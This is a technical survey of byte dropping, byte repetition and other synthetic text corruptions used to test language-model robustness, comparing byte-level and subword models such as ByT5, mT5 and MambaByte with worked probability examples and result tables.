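# Byte dropping, byte repetition and other synthetic text corruption as tests of language-model robustness

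## What dropping and repeating bytes does to text

Byte dropping and byte repetition deliberately damage text to test a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The tester deletes characters or bytes at random, or inserts extra copies of them, and compares the model's performance on the damaged text with its performance on the original. A model counts as robust if its performance drops only slightly. Researchers usually run the two tests alongside a few other artificial corruptions, such as putting everything in capitals, mostly to compare models that read raw bytes with models that read larger pieces of words.

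The usual set of corruptions comes from *ByT5* (2021), in which Xue, Barua and colleagues at Google built a byte-reading model and tested it on text with five kinds of artificial noise. They did this because people online mistype, repeat letters to stretch words and play with capitals, while speech recognition and predictive keyboards add other errors. Later papers on different model designs have kept the set nearly unchanged. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) used it, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) adopted it from that paper, and *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports accuracy under the same five operations.

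### Bytes, characters and tokens

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8 is the most common scheme for turning characters into bytes. An English letter takes one byte, so "cat" becomes 99, 97, 116. Most Hindi, Thai and Chinese characters take three, so 猫, Chinese for cat, becomes 231, 140, 171. For plain English, bytes and characters are in practice the same, and papers use the two words interchangeably, but in many other scripts a single character can take several bytes.

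Most language models process text as tokens rather than bytes. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these units, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a separate list of learned values for each one. Subword tokenizers keep common words whole and build the rest from pieces. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a tokenizer without an entry for "doghouse" produces "dog" and "house". Using tokens greatly shortens the sequence. In the multilingual text Xue and colleagues used for training, a token covered 4.1 bytes on average, from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. *MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.93 bytes and 1.48 subword tokens per word for a collection of old English books, or about four bytes per token.

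A byte-level model skips the tokenizer, and its vocabulary has only 256 entries plus a few special markers, but its sequences are about four times as long as those of a model with a tokenizer. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation needed for attention (the step that compares every position with every other) grows with the square of the sequence length.

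Damaged text is awkward for a subword model because the model relies on looking up tokens in a vocabulary. Suppose "owl" has its own entry and loses its middle letter. If the tokenizer has no entry for "ol", it has to use smaller pieces, perhaps "o" and "l", whose entries have no built-in connection with the entry for "owl". A byte-level model still receives two of the original three bytes, in the right order. The edit changes only one letter of its input, but can replace every token that a subword model would have received for the word. The byte-level model still has to learn that the remaining bytes probably mean "owl", and using bytes doesn't guarantee that it will.

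*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compares a model that reads bytes and groups them into words with a tokenizer-based baseline, and shows how each continues a prompt that stops mid-word. When a sentence about a quick brown fox broke off at "over the la", the byte-based model continued with "zy dog" and the baseline with "la la la la". After a prompt ending in "a ti", the byte-based model continued with "me" and the baseline with "ime". These examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. The baseline probably fails on the second prompt because it normally receives "time" as a single token, which gives it little practice in finishing the word from "ti".

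### The operations

The first five procedures in the table are those of Xue and colleagues. Wang and colleagues added the swap.

| Operation | Procedure | What "an owl" may become |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Delete each character with probability 10% | an ol |
| Repetition | Select each character with probability 20%; after a selected one, add one, two or three copies, each number equally likely | annn owl |
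| Antspeak | Capitalize every character and put spaces around it | A N O W L |
| Uppercase | Capitalize every character | AN OWL |
| Random case | Make each character upper or lower case at random | aN OWl |
| Character swap | Exchange neighbouring bytes with a set probability | na owl |

Antspeak changes the case and roughly doubles the length of the text, and it also hides where words begin and end. In the example, the gap between the two words looks like every other gap. A swap changes only the order of the letters, which is enough to turn "form" into "from".

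The recipes vary from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues drop and repeat bytes at several probabilities, and they also apply uppercase with a probability, so that it can affect only some of the letters. *Byte Latent Transformer* specifies repeating 20% of characters "up to a maximum of four times". This matches the original recipe if it means four copies in all, but if it means up to four extra copies, with each number equally likely, the text grows by 50% instead of 40%. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* deletes, scrambles or randomizes 10% of the characters in each word. This spreads the damage more evenly than independent draws, which leave some words unchanged and alter others twice. Because 10% of a five-letter word is half a letter, the rounding rule also determines whether short words change at all, so two tests that both delete 10% of characters may differ noticeably.

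### One sentence, damaged two ways

Take "The owl slept all night in the doghouse." It has 40 characters and therefore 40 bytes. Dropping at 10% removes four of them on average. A typical draw might take the w, the space after "slept", the g in "night" and the u:

> The ol sleptall niht in the doghose.

Repetition at 20% selects eight characters on average and gives each of them two extra copies, again on average. That makes 16 more characters, as in this draw:

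> The owllll sleept allll niiiighttt in the dooghoooousse.

The expected length after dropping is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 times the original, and after repetition it is 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.4 times. The growth alone can matter because models limit input length. A 1,000-byte passage grows to about 1,400 bytes, and Xue and colleagues trained their model on sequences of 1,024 bytes.

A word is unchanged only if all its letters are. At the usual rates, the chance of this for a five-letter word is 0.9^5 = 0.59 under dropping and 0.8^5 = 0.33 under repetition, so dropping alters about two fifths of five-letter words and repetition about two thirds. For the eight-word owl sentence, the expected number of altered words is 2.7 under dropping and 4.5 under repetition, and the draws above altered three and five.

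A toy tokenizer makes the effect on tokens easy to count. Its vocabulary contains "The", "the", "owl", "slept", "all", "night", "in", "dog" and "house", plus each letter in upper and lower case and the full stop. It reads from left to right, ignores spaces and takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches.

| Version of the sentence | Bytes | Toy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 |
| After dropping | 36 | 17 |
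| After repetition | 56 | 40 |
| Uppercase | 40 | 33 |

Dropping letters shortens the text but increases the token count, because the tokenizer splits "niht" into four single letters and "doghose" into "dog" and four single letters. Repetition multiplies the byte count by 1.4 and the token count by four. Converting the text to uppercase adds no bytes but causes the tokenizer to split every word into single letters.

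Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of entries, many of them fragments, so a real tokenizer would break the words into fewer pieces than this, though how many fewer depends on the vocabulary. But the toy example understates the damage in one respect. Many real tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so losing the space between "slept" and "all" would also have changed a token. As a rough estimate for real text, a token of average length, four bytes, escapes dropping with probability 0.9^4 = 0.66 and repetition with probability 0.8^4 = 0.41.

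### Why repetition destroys less than dropping

Repeating bytes damages more words than dropping them, but the result is plainly easier for a human to read. Repetition keeps the letters in their original order, so a reader can recover "Night" from "Niiiighttt" by reducing each run of identical letters to one. It hides only whether a run was originally one letter or two, as in "hop" and "hoop".

Even that loss is partial. "Hop" turns into "hoop" with probability 0.8 × (0.2/3) × 0.8, or about 4%, while "hoop" stays unchanged with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. If both words were equally likely beforehand, a reader who sees "hoop" should favour "hoop" as the original by nearly ten to one. If the reader sees "hoooop", the odds fall to five to three, and the reader has to use the rest of the sentence to decide.

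Dropping bytes is worse than repeating them because a dropped byte leaves no mark. The word "cat" in a corrupted text may be intact, or it may be "cart", "cast", "chat" or "coat" with a letter missing. Information theorists have studied this problem as the deletion channel, a communication line that loses each symbol with a fixed probability. Mitzenmacher (2009), in *A survey of results for deletion channels and related synchronization channels*, contrasts it with an erasure channel, which puts a question mark in place of each lost symbol. If the sender transmits 10101010 and the third, sixth and eighth bits are lost, the erasure channel delivers 10?01?1? and the deletion channel delivers 10011.

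The best guess about the original then depends on how many ways the received string fits inside each candidate, with letters in order and gaps allowed. The chance that a candidate produced the string is proportional to this number. "Hop" fits inside "hoop" in two ways, since either o could be the missing one, so dropping each byte with probability 10% turns "hoop" into "hop" with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9^3, about 15%. "Cat" fits inside "cart" in only one way, so the probability of turning "cart" into "cat" is half as large.

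Byte repetition corresponds to the sticky channel, which duplicates symbols but never loses any. *Capacity Bounds for Sticky Channels* (Mitzenmacher, 2008) gives the example of a typist who holds a key down too long. It treats a message as a series of blocks of identical symbols. Duplication can lengthen a block, but it doesn't change the number of blocks or their order. Mitzenmacher notes that the method can also handle deletions as long as no block disappears entirely. Apart from double letters, every block in an English word is one letter long, so dropping a letter nearly always removes a whole block. Sometimes the neighbouring blocks then merge, as when "level" loses its v and becomes "leel".

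The difference shows up in capacity, which is the most information per transmitted symbol that any code can carry reliably through the channel. A perfect binary channel has a capacity of 1, and an erasure channel that loses 10% of its bits has a capacity of 0.9. For a channel that deletes 10% of its bits, Mitzenmacher's survey gives bounds of 0.562 and 0.689; nobody had an exact formula. For a channel that doubles each bit with probability 10%, Cheraghchi and Ribeiro (2018), in *Sharp Analytical Capacity Upper Bounds for Sticky and Related Channels*, list a capacity of about 0.741. The gap between deletion and duplication widens as the rate rises. At 90%, the deletion channel has a capacity of less than 0.05, while the duplication channel has a capacity of about 0.947, which is higher than at 10%. Duplication does harm only because the receiver doesn't know how many copies of each bit there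 are. If the channel doubled every bit, the receiver could just discard every second one.

These figures are limited evidence about text. They describe messages specially encoded to survive the noise, which English spelling is not. They also compare deletion and duplication at equal rates, while the language-model tests usually delete at 10% and duplicate at 20%. Duplication at 20% has a capacity of about 0.661, which lies between the bounds for deletion at 10%, so the binary bounds do not show which setting is harsher.

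Duplication does more damage to binary strings than to English, however. In a random string of bits, half of all adjacent pairs are identical, so blocks of two or more identical bits are common and their lengths carry much of the message. English has few double letters, so uncertainty about block lengths loses little information. Deletions also do less damage in a larger alphabet, and for very large alphabets Mitzenmacher describes codes that come close to the erasure figure. But those codes depend on cross-checks that the sender adds, while a reader trying to recover the original word from "cat" has only the context.

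### Characters or bytes

The term "byte dropping" is often used loosely. Xue and colleagues drop and repeat whole characters, or strictly speaking Unicode codepoints, the numbered entries in the Unicode standard. Wang and colleagues drop and repeat bytes. They use English books, where nearly every character is one byte, so the two procedures have almost the same effect, but the effects would differ in Hindi, Thai or Chinese.

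If a tester drops each character of a Chinese text with 10% probability, about 10% of the characters disappear and the rest stay intact. If the tester drops each byte with 10% probability instead, a three-byte character stays intact with probability 0.9^3 = 0.73, so about 27% of such characters are damaged. A character disappears completely only when all three bytes are dropped, which happens about once in a thousand times. The other damaged characters leave one or two stray bytes behind. These bytes are invalid on their own because the first byte of a UTF-8 character specifies how many bytes must follow, and the following bytes come from a separate range. For example, 猫 without its middle byte is 231, 171, which is not valid UTF-8.

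Dropping bytes at a 10% rate corrupts Khmer text much more than English text. The average Khmer token is nine bytes long and holds about three characters. The probability that such a token stays intact is 0.9^9 = 0.39 under byte dropping, compared with 0.9^3 = 0.73 under character dropping.

Software handles the stray bytes in different ways. A strict decoder rejects the text, a lenient one skips the illegal bytes, and others print a replacement symbol. Xue and colleagues used a lenient decoder to clean up their model's output, although they never saw the model produce an illegal sequence.

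The effect of byte repetition can depend heavily on the decoder. At a 20% repetition rate, 49% of three-byte characters are altered, and a strict decoder would reject all of them. A lenient decoder recovers most of them because it skips an extra copy of the first or last byte. But if the middle byte of 猫 is repeated, the decoder reads 231, 140, 140, which is a valid but different Chinese character, and then skips the leftover 171. As a result, lenient decoding gets about 20% of three-byte characters wrong.

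A byte-level model can process the damaged byte sequence directly. A tokenizer that requires valid text needs a decoder first, so the two models may receive different input. Dropping whole characters avoids this problem and is therefore the fairer way to compare models in any language whose characters take more than one byte each in UTF-8.

### When the damage changes the answer

All these tests depend on the right answer staying the same while the text gets harder to read. It usually does, but dropped bytes can also change the meaning. When each byte has a 10% chance of being dropped, "100" becomes "10" 16% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), and "atypical" becomes "typical" about 5% of the time. The change from "can't" to "can" is much rarer, at 0.7%, because it requires dropping both the apostrophe and the t.

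Repetition does more harm to numbers than to words. Readers can recognize "niiiight" as a corrupted "night" because it is not a word, but a number with repeated digits is still a number, so the error can go unnoticed. Repetition at 20% changes 36% of all 10s into another number, such as 100, 110 or 1000, while dropping at 10% damages only 19% of them. Changes of case can do similar harm on a smaller scale, since "us" and "US" are identical in capitals.

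A model that reads such a corrupted passage correctly may give an answer that is wrong by the original key, and this counts as a failure of robustness. Xue and colleagues describe no step for screening out such cases. They are probably uncommon in stories and everyday descriptions and more common in arithmetic, dates and prices, so the same corruption rate can be a fair test on one benchmark and a partly invalid one on another. In principle, these cases lower the scores of byte-level and subword models alike, so they distort the size of a loss more than the ranking of the models.

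### Graceful degradation

A degradation curve plots performance against corruption rate. Drawing one requires tests at several rates, because each rate gives only one point. Degradation is graceful if the curve falls gradually as the rate rises, with no sudden collapse.

Dropping bytes damages text steeply but smoothly as the rate rises. The share of five-letter words that survive intact falls from 77% at a drop rate of 5% to 59% at 10%, 33% at 20% and 17% at 30%. If a model's performance holds steady up to some rate and then plunges, the cause is how the model handles the text or how the tester scores the answers. A model that could use only intact words would decline at least roughly in step with these percentages, and one that can also use damaged text such as "niht" and "doghose" should stay above them.

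Graceful degradation describes the shape of the curve, not its height, so a poor model can degrade gracefully. On four-option questions, guessing scores about 25%, so a model already near that level will look steady however corrupted the text is. Tests at a single fixed rate, 10% for dropping and 20% for repetition, cannot show the curve's shape. Antspeak and full uppercase have no rate to vary, so they have no such curve.

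## ByT5 and mT5 fine-tuned and tested on corrupted text

Six years before the ByT5 experiments, another group at Google had already hidden random bytes from a model, but only while training it.

### Byte-dropout in training

In *Multilingual Language Processing From Bytes*, Gillick, Brunk and colleagues (2015) built a small neural network that read text 60 bytes at a time. In one task it labelled each word's part of speech, and in another it picked out names of people, places and organizations. Although the network had only about 900,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns), it soon began to overfit, fitting the training text too closely to do well on new text. To counter this, they replaced a random share of the input bytes with a special DROP symbol during training and left the correct labels unchanged. They called this method byte-dropout and used a rate of 20% for parts of speech and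 30% for names.

Byte-dropout raised average accuracy on parts of speech from 95.35% to 95.85% across 13 languages. On names, it raised F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed answers, from 78.76 to 82.13 across four languages. In both cases, the models already used standard dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero. Gillick and colleagues suggest that byte-dropout pushes the model to use more distant context instead of memorizing short sequences.

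They used byte-dropout to improve performance on ordinary text and did not measure the model's performance on corrupted text. The method also removes less information than its name implies, because the DROP symbol marks the place of each missing byte, as in an erasure channel.

### The two models and the two tasks

Xue and colleagues made ByT5 by changing mT5 as little as possible. mT5 is an earlier Google model that reads text in over 100 languages as subword tokens. Both models have one stack of layers that processes the input (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). Both learned from the same collection of web pages by filling in gaps in the text. The noise tests compare the Large versions, which have 1.23 billion parameters each.

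In the first task, XNLI, a model reads two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Random guessing is right about 33% of the time. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on English examples of this task, then tested them in 15 languages. They corrupted both sentences.

The second task, TyDiQA, consists of questions in nine languages, each with a passage in the same language that contains the answer. Fine-tuning covered all nine languages, and the noise affected only the passage.

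Xue and colleagues tested the models in two settings. With learnable noise, they applied the same kind of corruption in fine-tuning and testing, so the models could adapt to it. With unseen noise, they fine-tuned on clean text and corrupted only the test data, which is closer to deployment, where a model may encounter errors that nobody planned for.

The table gives the clean scores and the points lost under each corruption, with mT5 first and ByT5 second. XNLI scores are accuracy in percent, and TyDiQA scores are F1. All are averages over languages, and the last two rows cover only languages with capital letters.

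| | XNLI, unseen noise | XNLI, learnable noise | TyDiQA, learnable noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 81.1 / 79.7 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 85.3 / 87.7 |
| Dropping | −18.3 / −11.4 | −10.2 / −8.2 | −19.9 / −18.4 |
| Repetition | −12.3 / −5.9 | −8.5 / −4.1 | −11.0 / −3.1 |
| Add/drop/mutate | −11.4 / −10.9 | −9.2 / −8.0 | −28.5 / −24.3 |
| Antspeak | −34.4 / −24.4 | −32.0 / −8.7 | −17.5 / −4.3 |
| Uppercase | −8.1 / −1.7 | −7.0 / −1.5 | −7.6 / −1.0 |
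| Random case | −19.2 / −5.9 | −25.7 / −1.5 | −13.9 / −1.2 |

The add/drop/mutate corruption did not become part of the usual set. Each character position has a 10% chance of being edited, and the edit is equally likely to insert a random character, delete the existing one or replace it.

### Dropping and repetition

On average, ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every row of the table. Under unseen noise, dropping cut mT5's accuracy on XNLI from 81.1% to 62.8% and ByT5's from 79.7% to 68.3%. Repetition reduced accuracy to 68.8% for mT5 and 73.8% for ByT5. Both models lost less accuracy to repetition than to dropping, even though repetition alters more words. This would be expected if the models can partly reverse the repetition.

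Fine-tuning on dropped text recovered 8.1 points for mT5 and 3.2 for ByT5, shrinking the difference between their losses from 6.9 points to 2.0. Most of mT5's extra loss from dropping therefore came from a lack of training on broken words. For repetition, the difference shrank less, from 6.4 points to 4.4.

Comparing accuracy losses also makes ByT5's lead look larger than it is, because ByT5 scores 1.4 points lower than mT5 on clean XNLI. After fine-tuning on dropped text, ByT5 scores 71.5% on the corrupted test and mT5 scores 70.9%, so a developer who can train for this kind of noise would gain almost nothing on this task by choosing ByT5. Under add/drop/mutate, mT5 scores slightly higher on the corrupted text, with 69.7% against ByT5's 68.8% when the noise is unseen. Xue and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

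When the noise was unseen, mT5 lost 18.3 points to pure dropping but only 11.4 to the add/drop/mutate mixture at the same rate, while ByT5 lost about 11 points to both. This is also puzzling, because the mixture should break up roughly as many words as dropping does and so should hurt a subword model about equally. Xue and colleagues don't explain the difference. ByT5's advantage evidently depends heavily on the type of edit, and a result for dropping may not carry over to typing errors in general.

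### Noise learned in English only

All the XNLI fine-tuning examples were in English, so the models could learn the noise only in English, and the results in other languages show how well that learning transferred. After fine-tuning on Antspeak, ByT5 lost 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Spanish and 1.7 in German, but 15.3 in Greek and 16.9 in Bulgarian.

This also explains the oddest result in the table, that random case lowered mT5's score more when it had trained on the noise (25.7 points) than when it had not (19.2). Training on the noise helped in English, where the loss fell from 21.0 points to 13.2. But the loss grew in all nine other languages, from 21.3 to 30.3 in German and from 18.9 to 35.1 in Turkish. Random capitals break words into unusual tokens, and mT5 probably adapted to fragments of English words, which are little help in reading Turkish. ByT5 lost at most 3.7 points in any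 language.

ByT5's advantage under dropping disappears in two of the languages. With learnable noise, dropping lowered ByT5's score slightly more than mT5's on Chinese XNLI (5.6 points against 5.1) and clearly more on Korean TyDiQA (22.3 against 18.1). A Chinese character is often a whole word, and a Korean one is a syllable. The test drops whole characters, so a byte-level model has none of a missing character's bytes left to use.

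### Repairing the answer in TyDiQA

TyDiQA is harder under noise because the expected answer is not corrupted. Suppose a passage says that an owl slept in the doghouse, and the question asks where it slept. If a dropped letter turns the word into "doghose", the model has to find "doghose" in the passage and write "doghouse", because copying the damaged word would earn no credit.

Both models learned to make such repairs. Repetition leaves only a third of five-letter words intact, so a model that just copied from the passage would probably lose more than half its score. ByT5 lost 3.1 of its 87.7 points, so it reversed nearly all the damage that would have affected its score. mT5 lost 11.0 points, so it also repaired many answers, but less reliably.

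With dropping, the two models did almost equally badly, losing 18.4 and 19.9 points. A model can restore a common word such as "doghouse" because it knows the word. It has much less information for restoring an unfamiliar name, and if a year has lost a digit, only the rest of the passage can supply it. Much of the loss in both models is probably due to information that is missing from the passage and can't be recovered, however a model reads its input.

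Xue and colleagues didn't test TyDiQA with unseen noise. Fine-tuning on clean passages teaches a model to copy its answer from the text, and they thought it unreasonable to expect such a model to correct spelling on its own.

### Is byte input the cause?

ByT5 and mT5 have the same number of parameters, but they differ in more than their input.

| | mT5-Large | ByT5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 24 | 36 |
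| Decoder layers | 24 | 12 |
| Share of parameters tied to the vocabulary | 42% | 0.06% |
| Average gap to fill in pre-training | 3 tokens, or about 12 bytes | 20 bytes |
| Text seen in pre-training | About four times as much as ByT5 | About a quarter as much as mT5 |

Some of these differences could make ByT5 more robust regardless of what it reads. Interpreting a damaged sentence is mainly the encoder's function, and ByT5's encoder has 50% more layers than mT5's. In mT5, 42% of the parameters belong to particular vocabulary entries, which leaves about 710 million for the layers that process every input. ByT5 has nearly all of its 1.23 billion parameters in those layers. It also uses more computation per word because its sequences are longer.

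Removing the large vocabulary freed parameters for use elsewhere in the model, which can fairly be counted as a benefit of byte input when choosing a model of a given size. Crediting byte input with any robustness those parameters add is less convincing, because a larger subword model might get the same benefit from its extra layers.

mT5 probably has an advantage over ByT5 because it was trained on more text. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) reports that real typing errors reduce the performance of mT5 models by 2.27% on average, compared with 3.67% for Falcon and 4.27% for BLOOM, two other subword models. Its main hypothesis is that mT5 is more robust because it has seen more text. If so, ByT5 did well in the noise tests despite having seen less text than mT5.

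Xue and colleagues trained several variants that could have separated these factors, but they report only clean scores for them. The variants include an mT5 with 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, a ByT5 with 24 of each and the same layer widths as mT5-Large, and CharT5, which has a vocabulary of 47,198 single characters. The deeper encoder raised mT5's clean score by 0.4 points on XNLI and 1.8 on TyDiQA. Running the deeper mT5 on corrupted text would have tested the effect of depth under noise, and running CharT5 would have shown whether characters work as well as bytes.

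The pattern of losses still suggests that tokenization is a large part of the cause. The clearest evidence is uppercasing, which removes no letters but lowered mT5's score by 8.1 points and ByT5's by 1.7 when the noise was unseen. Uppercasing changes ByT5's input too, since "a" is byte 97 and "A" is byte 65, but English has only 26 such pairs to learn, and each applies to every word containing the letter. A subword model has to learn separately how thousands of ordinary tokens relate to the fragments that replace them in capitals. Extra encoder layers might help with this, but they don't obviously explain why capitals are such a problem for mT5.

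More recent work supports this explanation. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that replacing characters at random changes a token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as removing whole words at the same rate. It also reports that a character-level model with the same training objective as subword models stays robust to character noise.

Even so, ByT5 doesn't lose fewer points than mT5 on every task. In *Bi-Phone*, Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smaller Base versions of both models on clean text. They then misspelled about 30% of the words in part of each test question, imitating the way Hindi and Bengali speakers may spell English by ear. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ByT5 lost 5.2 points and mT5 lost 9.3. On RTE, an inference task similar to XNLI, ByT5 lost 10.8 points and mT5 lost 6.5, although ByT5 still scored higher on the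 misspelled text. RTE has only 277 test questions, so the difference in losses is 12 answers, which is weak evidence of a real reversal.

### Byte2Word and the wrong word boundaries

In *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling*, Lee, Guo and Qiu (2022) tested Byte2Word, a compromise between bytes and words. The model splits text into words with fixed rules, combines the bytes of each word into a single vector, and passes the vectors to a 24-layer encoder. The sequence is therefore no longer than a subword model's, but the model doesn't need a vocabulary entry for each word it reads.

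Lee and colleagues compared it with BERT, a subword model, and with the encoder of ByT5-Base. They used MNLI, the English task from which XNLI was translated, and four of the five usual corruptions, all applied as learnable noise. The table shows accuracy in percent on the first of MNLI's two test sets.

| | Byte2Word | BERT | ByT5 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.1 | 86.4 | 84.2 |
| Dropping | 77.2 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
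| Repetition | 85.8 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| Uppercase | 86.5 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Random case | 74.1 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Random case, added after cutting into words | 85.9 | not tested | not tested |

Repetition and uppercase barely affected Byte2Word, but it lost 12 points on random case, nearly as many as BERT. This happened because the software starts a new word at a capital in the middle of a word, as well as at spaces and punctuation. The rule exists because programmers often write names like "dogHouse", but random capitals trigger it constantly. If it splits wherever a capital follows a lowercase letter, each pair of neighbouring letters has a one in four chance of being split, and a five-letter word gets one false split on average. For example, "niGHt" would become "ni" and "GHt".

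When Lee and colleagues added the random capitals after this step, accuracy rose to 85.9%. The model's design, its pre-training and the type of noise were the same, so the false boundaries alone account for nearly 12 points. This is cleaner evidence of the effect of cutting text in the wrong places than the comparison of ByT5 with mT5. It also means that reading bytes gives little protection if a fixed rule groups them badly first.

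Dropping was the only other corruption under which ByT5 did better than Byte2Word, with a loss of 5.5 points against 8.9. Lee and colleagues point out that ByT5 was trained on a much larger collection of web text, which contains plenty of errors, while Byte2Word was trained on Wikipedia and books. The rules for splitting text into words may also have contributed, because a dropped space joins two words into one, whereas a repeated space makes no difference to a program that splits at spaces.

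### MANTa and mixed edits

Godey, Castagné and colleagues (2022), in *MANTa*, replaced the fixed rules with a small network that estimates how likely each byte is to mark a boundary between blocks. The model then combines the bytes of each block into one vector. The network trains together with the rest of the model, so fine-tuning on noisy text can change where the boundaries fall, whereas a standard tokenizer stays the same.

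Godey and colleagues tested robustness to noise on SST-2, a set of English film-review sentences that a model has to classify as positive or negative. They altered 5%, 10% or 15% of the byte positions, with deletion, insertion and replacement equally likely. They compared three models they had trained themselves, MANTa and small versions of ByT5 and T5. T5 is the English subword model on which mT5 is based.

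T5, ByT5 and MANTa performed similarly at every noise rate when only the test text was noisy. When the fine-tuning text was noisy too, ByT5 and MANTa adapted about equally well, but T5's accuracy fell quickly as the rate rose. Xue and colleagues found the opposite for dropping, where training on the noise brought the subword model closer to ByT5.

The type of edit may explain part of the conflict. MANTa's test uses almost the same mixture of edits as add/drop/mutate. With that noise, Xue and colleagues also found hardly any difference between ByT5 and mT5 on XNLI when the noise was unseen (0.5 points) and a slightly larger one when it was learnable (1.2 points). mT5 did unusually badly on pure dropping when it had not been fine-tuned on dropped text.

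ByT5 also had less chance to show an advantage in the MANTa test. To keep compute comparable, Godey and colleagues pre-trained ByT5 for only as long as MANTa, and because ByT5 is much slower, it processed only about a fifth as many bytes. SST-2 is also relatively easy even with corrupted text, since a single intact word such as "dreadful" can be enough to reveal the sentiment.

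## MambaByte and the perplexity of clean text that follows corrupted text

The noise tests of ByT5, Byte2Word and MANTa all relied on labelled examples. Wang and colleagues tested MambaByte by scoring it on about 3.5 million words, which needed no labels because the text itself contains the right answers.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next:

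PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(word | everything before it))

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices for the next token. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that assigns equal probability to 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000.

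A byte-level model makes more predictions per word than a subword model, and each one is easier, so their raw scores are not comparable. Wang and colleagues convert both to perplexity per word by multiplying the average loss per byte by 5.93, or per token by 1.48, before taking the exponential. On clean test books, MambaByte has a word-level perplexity of 33.0 and its subword counterpart, Mamba, has 33.9. These correspond to about 1.8 per byte and 10.8 per token, so MambaByte would look six times better without the conversion.

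*Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) notes that word-level scores reduce tokenizer bias but don't eliminate it. For instance, a subword model can often build the same word from several different token sequences, and the usual score counts only one of them.

### Clean chunks after corrupted ones

The books come from PG19, a collection of English books published before 1919. Wang and colleagues cut the test books into 100-word chunks and corrupt every odd-numbered chunk. The model reads all the chunks in order, but the researchers measure perplexity only on the untouched even-numbered chunks and report how far it rises above the perplexity without noise.

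Suppose a corrupted chunk contains "The ol sleptall niht in the doghose" and the clean chunk after it begins "At dawn the owl". Perplexity rises if the corruption makes "owl" harder to predict, but the model isn't scored on predicting "ol". The test therefore measures how much corrupted context worsens later predictions, which is only indirect evidence of how well the model reads corrupted text.

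A chunk is about 593 bytes or 148 tokens. MambaByte was trained on sequences of 8,192 bytes, and a sequence of that length would hold about 14 chunks, seven of them corrupted. Every scored word is within 100 words of corrupted text, but most also have some clean text directly before them.

MambaByte and Mamba are a closer match than ByT5 and mT5. They share the Mamba design and training books, and MambaByte has 972 million parameters to Mamba's 1.03 billion. A Mamba model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier positions. At each step, the model calculates how much to update the summary, from ignoring the new input to overwriting the summary with it. In principle it can learn to ignore noise, but if it lets noise in, the effect on the summary lasts until later text replaces it. Neither model trained on corrupted text.

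### Damaged context and damaged targets

Scoring the corrupted words would test something very different, because even a perfect reader can't predict random noise. Repetition at 20% adds about 1.04 bits of randomness per byte, or 6.2 bits per word. Each extra bit per word doubles the perplexity, so the noise alone would multiply it by about 70. Dropping at 10% could multiply it by at most seven. Repetition would therefore look far more harmful than dropping, although text with repeated bytes is easier to read.

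*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) replaces characters at random in the test sentences themselves. A subword model's perplexity per token rose by up to 294 times, while that of a model that reads text as images changed far less. When the noise falls on the words to be predicted, perplexity reflects both how hard it is to use a damaged context and how hard it is to guess which characters the noise will replace. Corruption also changes the number of tokens over which the score is averaged. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems because they score the same words in every condition.

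### Large differences for dropping, almost none for repetition

The table shows how much each corruption raised word-level perplexity. The last two columns give the rises in extra bits per word, calculated from the clean scores of 33.9 and 33.0.

| Corruption | Mamba, rise | MambaByte, rise | Mamba, extra bits | MambaByte, extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping, 5% | +16.9 | +8.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
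| Dropping, 30% | +213.2 | +31.7 | 2.87 | 0.97 |
| Repetition, 5% | +6.3 | +6.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repetition, 30% | +28.4 | +26.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Antspeak | +58,300 | +28.3 | 10.7 | 0.89 |

Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so it exaggerates large losses. Under dropping at 30%, Mamba's rise in perplexity is nearly seven times MambaByte's, but its loss in bits is three times as large. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of damaged context, compared log losses, which differ from bits only by a constant factor.

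The repetition results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that Mamba degrades significantly more than MambaByte "across all noise conditions". The models differ by 0.1 points at 5% repetition and 1.8 points at 30%, and relative to each model's clean score, MambaByte lost slightly more at 5%. These small gaps also conflict with the ByT5 experiments, where repetition separated the models almost as widely as dropping did when the noise was unseen.

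The MambaByte paper singles out antspeak and character swaps as especially hard on the subword model. Heavy swapping raised MambaByte's perplexity about as much as heavy dropping or repetition. However, *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that shuffling a whole sequence hurt a byte-level model much more than a subword model. Shuffling bytes breaks up words, whereas shuffling tokens keeps the bytes within each token in order. The byte-level model recovered best when the shuffling stayed within small blocks, and swapping neighbouring bytes is similarly local.

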